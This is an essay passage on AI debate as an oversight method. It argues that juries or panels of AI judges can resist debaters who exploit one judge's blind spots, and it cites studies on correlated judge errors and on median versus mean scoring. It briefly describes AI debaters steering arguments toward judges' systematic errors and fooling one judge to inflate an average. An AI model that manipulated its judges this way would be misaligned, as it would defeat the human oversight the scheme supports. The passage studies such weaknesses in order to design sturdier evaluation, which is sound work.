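A panel might prevent one judge's weakness from deciding a case. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes having juries of people judge debates between AI models. Debaters can exploit a single judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards them, which would be harder with jurors who have different blind spots.

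If nine jurors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. But if an advocate finds a question on which each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. A jury's average accuracy can hide such failures. Voudouris recognises that a majority can do worse than one juror when jurors share biases. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata also consider it crucial to know how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater can steer it towards.

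AI judges appear to share many of their errors. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) had nine leading models from seven families judge how two statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. Kohli also found that the best single judge beat the panel, because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted it.

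Other tests point the same way:

- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 confident errors by Jev, a different kind of AI judge. A panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key.
- *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an evaluation of a medical system for children. Panels agreed with doctors no more closely than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the doctors.
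- In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best small judges were wrong answers they had accepted. A panel of judges that are all too lenient will usually be too lenient as well.

These results are about AI models, so they don't refute the proposal for human juries. Voting did improve people's accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment, and panels of different AI models gained more from discussion than panels of identical models.

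Panels may also make outcomes depend less on which judge a party gets. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), replacing the only AI judge changed 7.9% of outcomes, while removing one judge from a panel of four changed 3.8%. This comparison is biased in favour of the panel, because removing one of four judges is a smaller change than replacing the only one.

How the panel combines its scores matters too. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL* that one faulty judge can badly distort a simple average. If three judges score an argument 5, 5 and 6 out of 10 and an advocate fools a fourth into giving it 10, the average is 6.5, but the median is 5.5.

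Ancient Athens used large, randomly chosen panels because they were harder to game, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. Choosing AI judges at random would make it harder for a company to tailor its brief by testing it on one model. Random selection would help less if the models shared weaknesses, as judges from different model families did in Zhou's experiment.

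### What a judge might miss

Reducing the influence of style can also make a judge miss good points. Suppose a tenant's long, angry account mentions that the landlord's notice arrived on the third of the month, which shows that it came too late. A model that condenses the account might cut the date along with the anger, and a judge trained to discount emotional writing might overlook it. If only one judge on a panel noticed the date, the others could outvote it.

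Tone can also carry information. If a rewrite makes a witness who is "fairly sure" sound certain, it changes the evidence.

Researchers would have to test the judge on both right and wrong answers to detect this drawback. If rewriting lowered an advocate's win rate equally for right and wrong answers, the judge would be harder to persuade but no more accurate.
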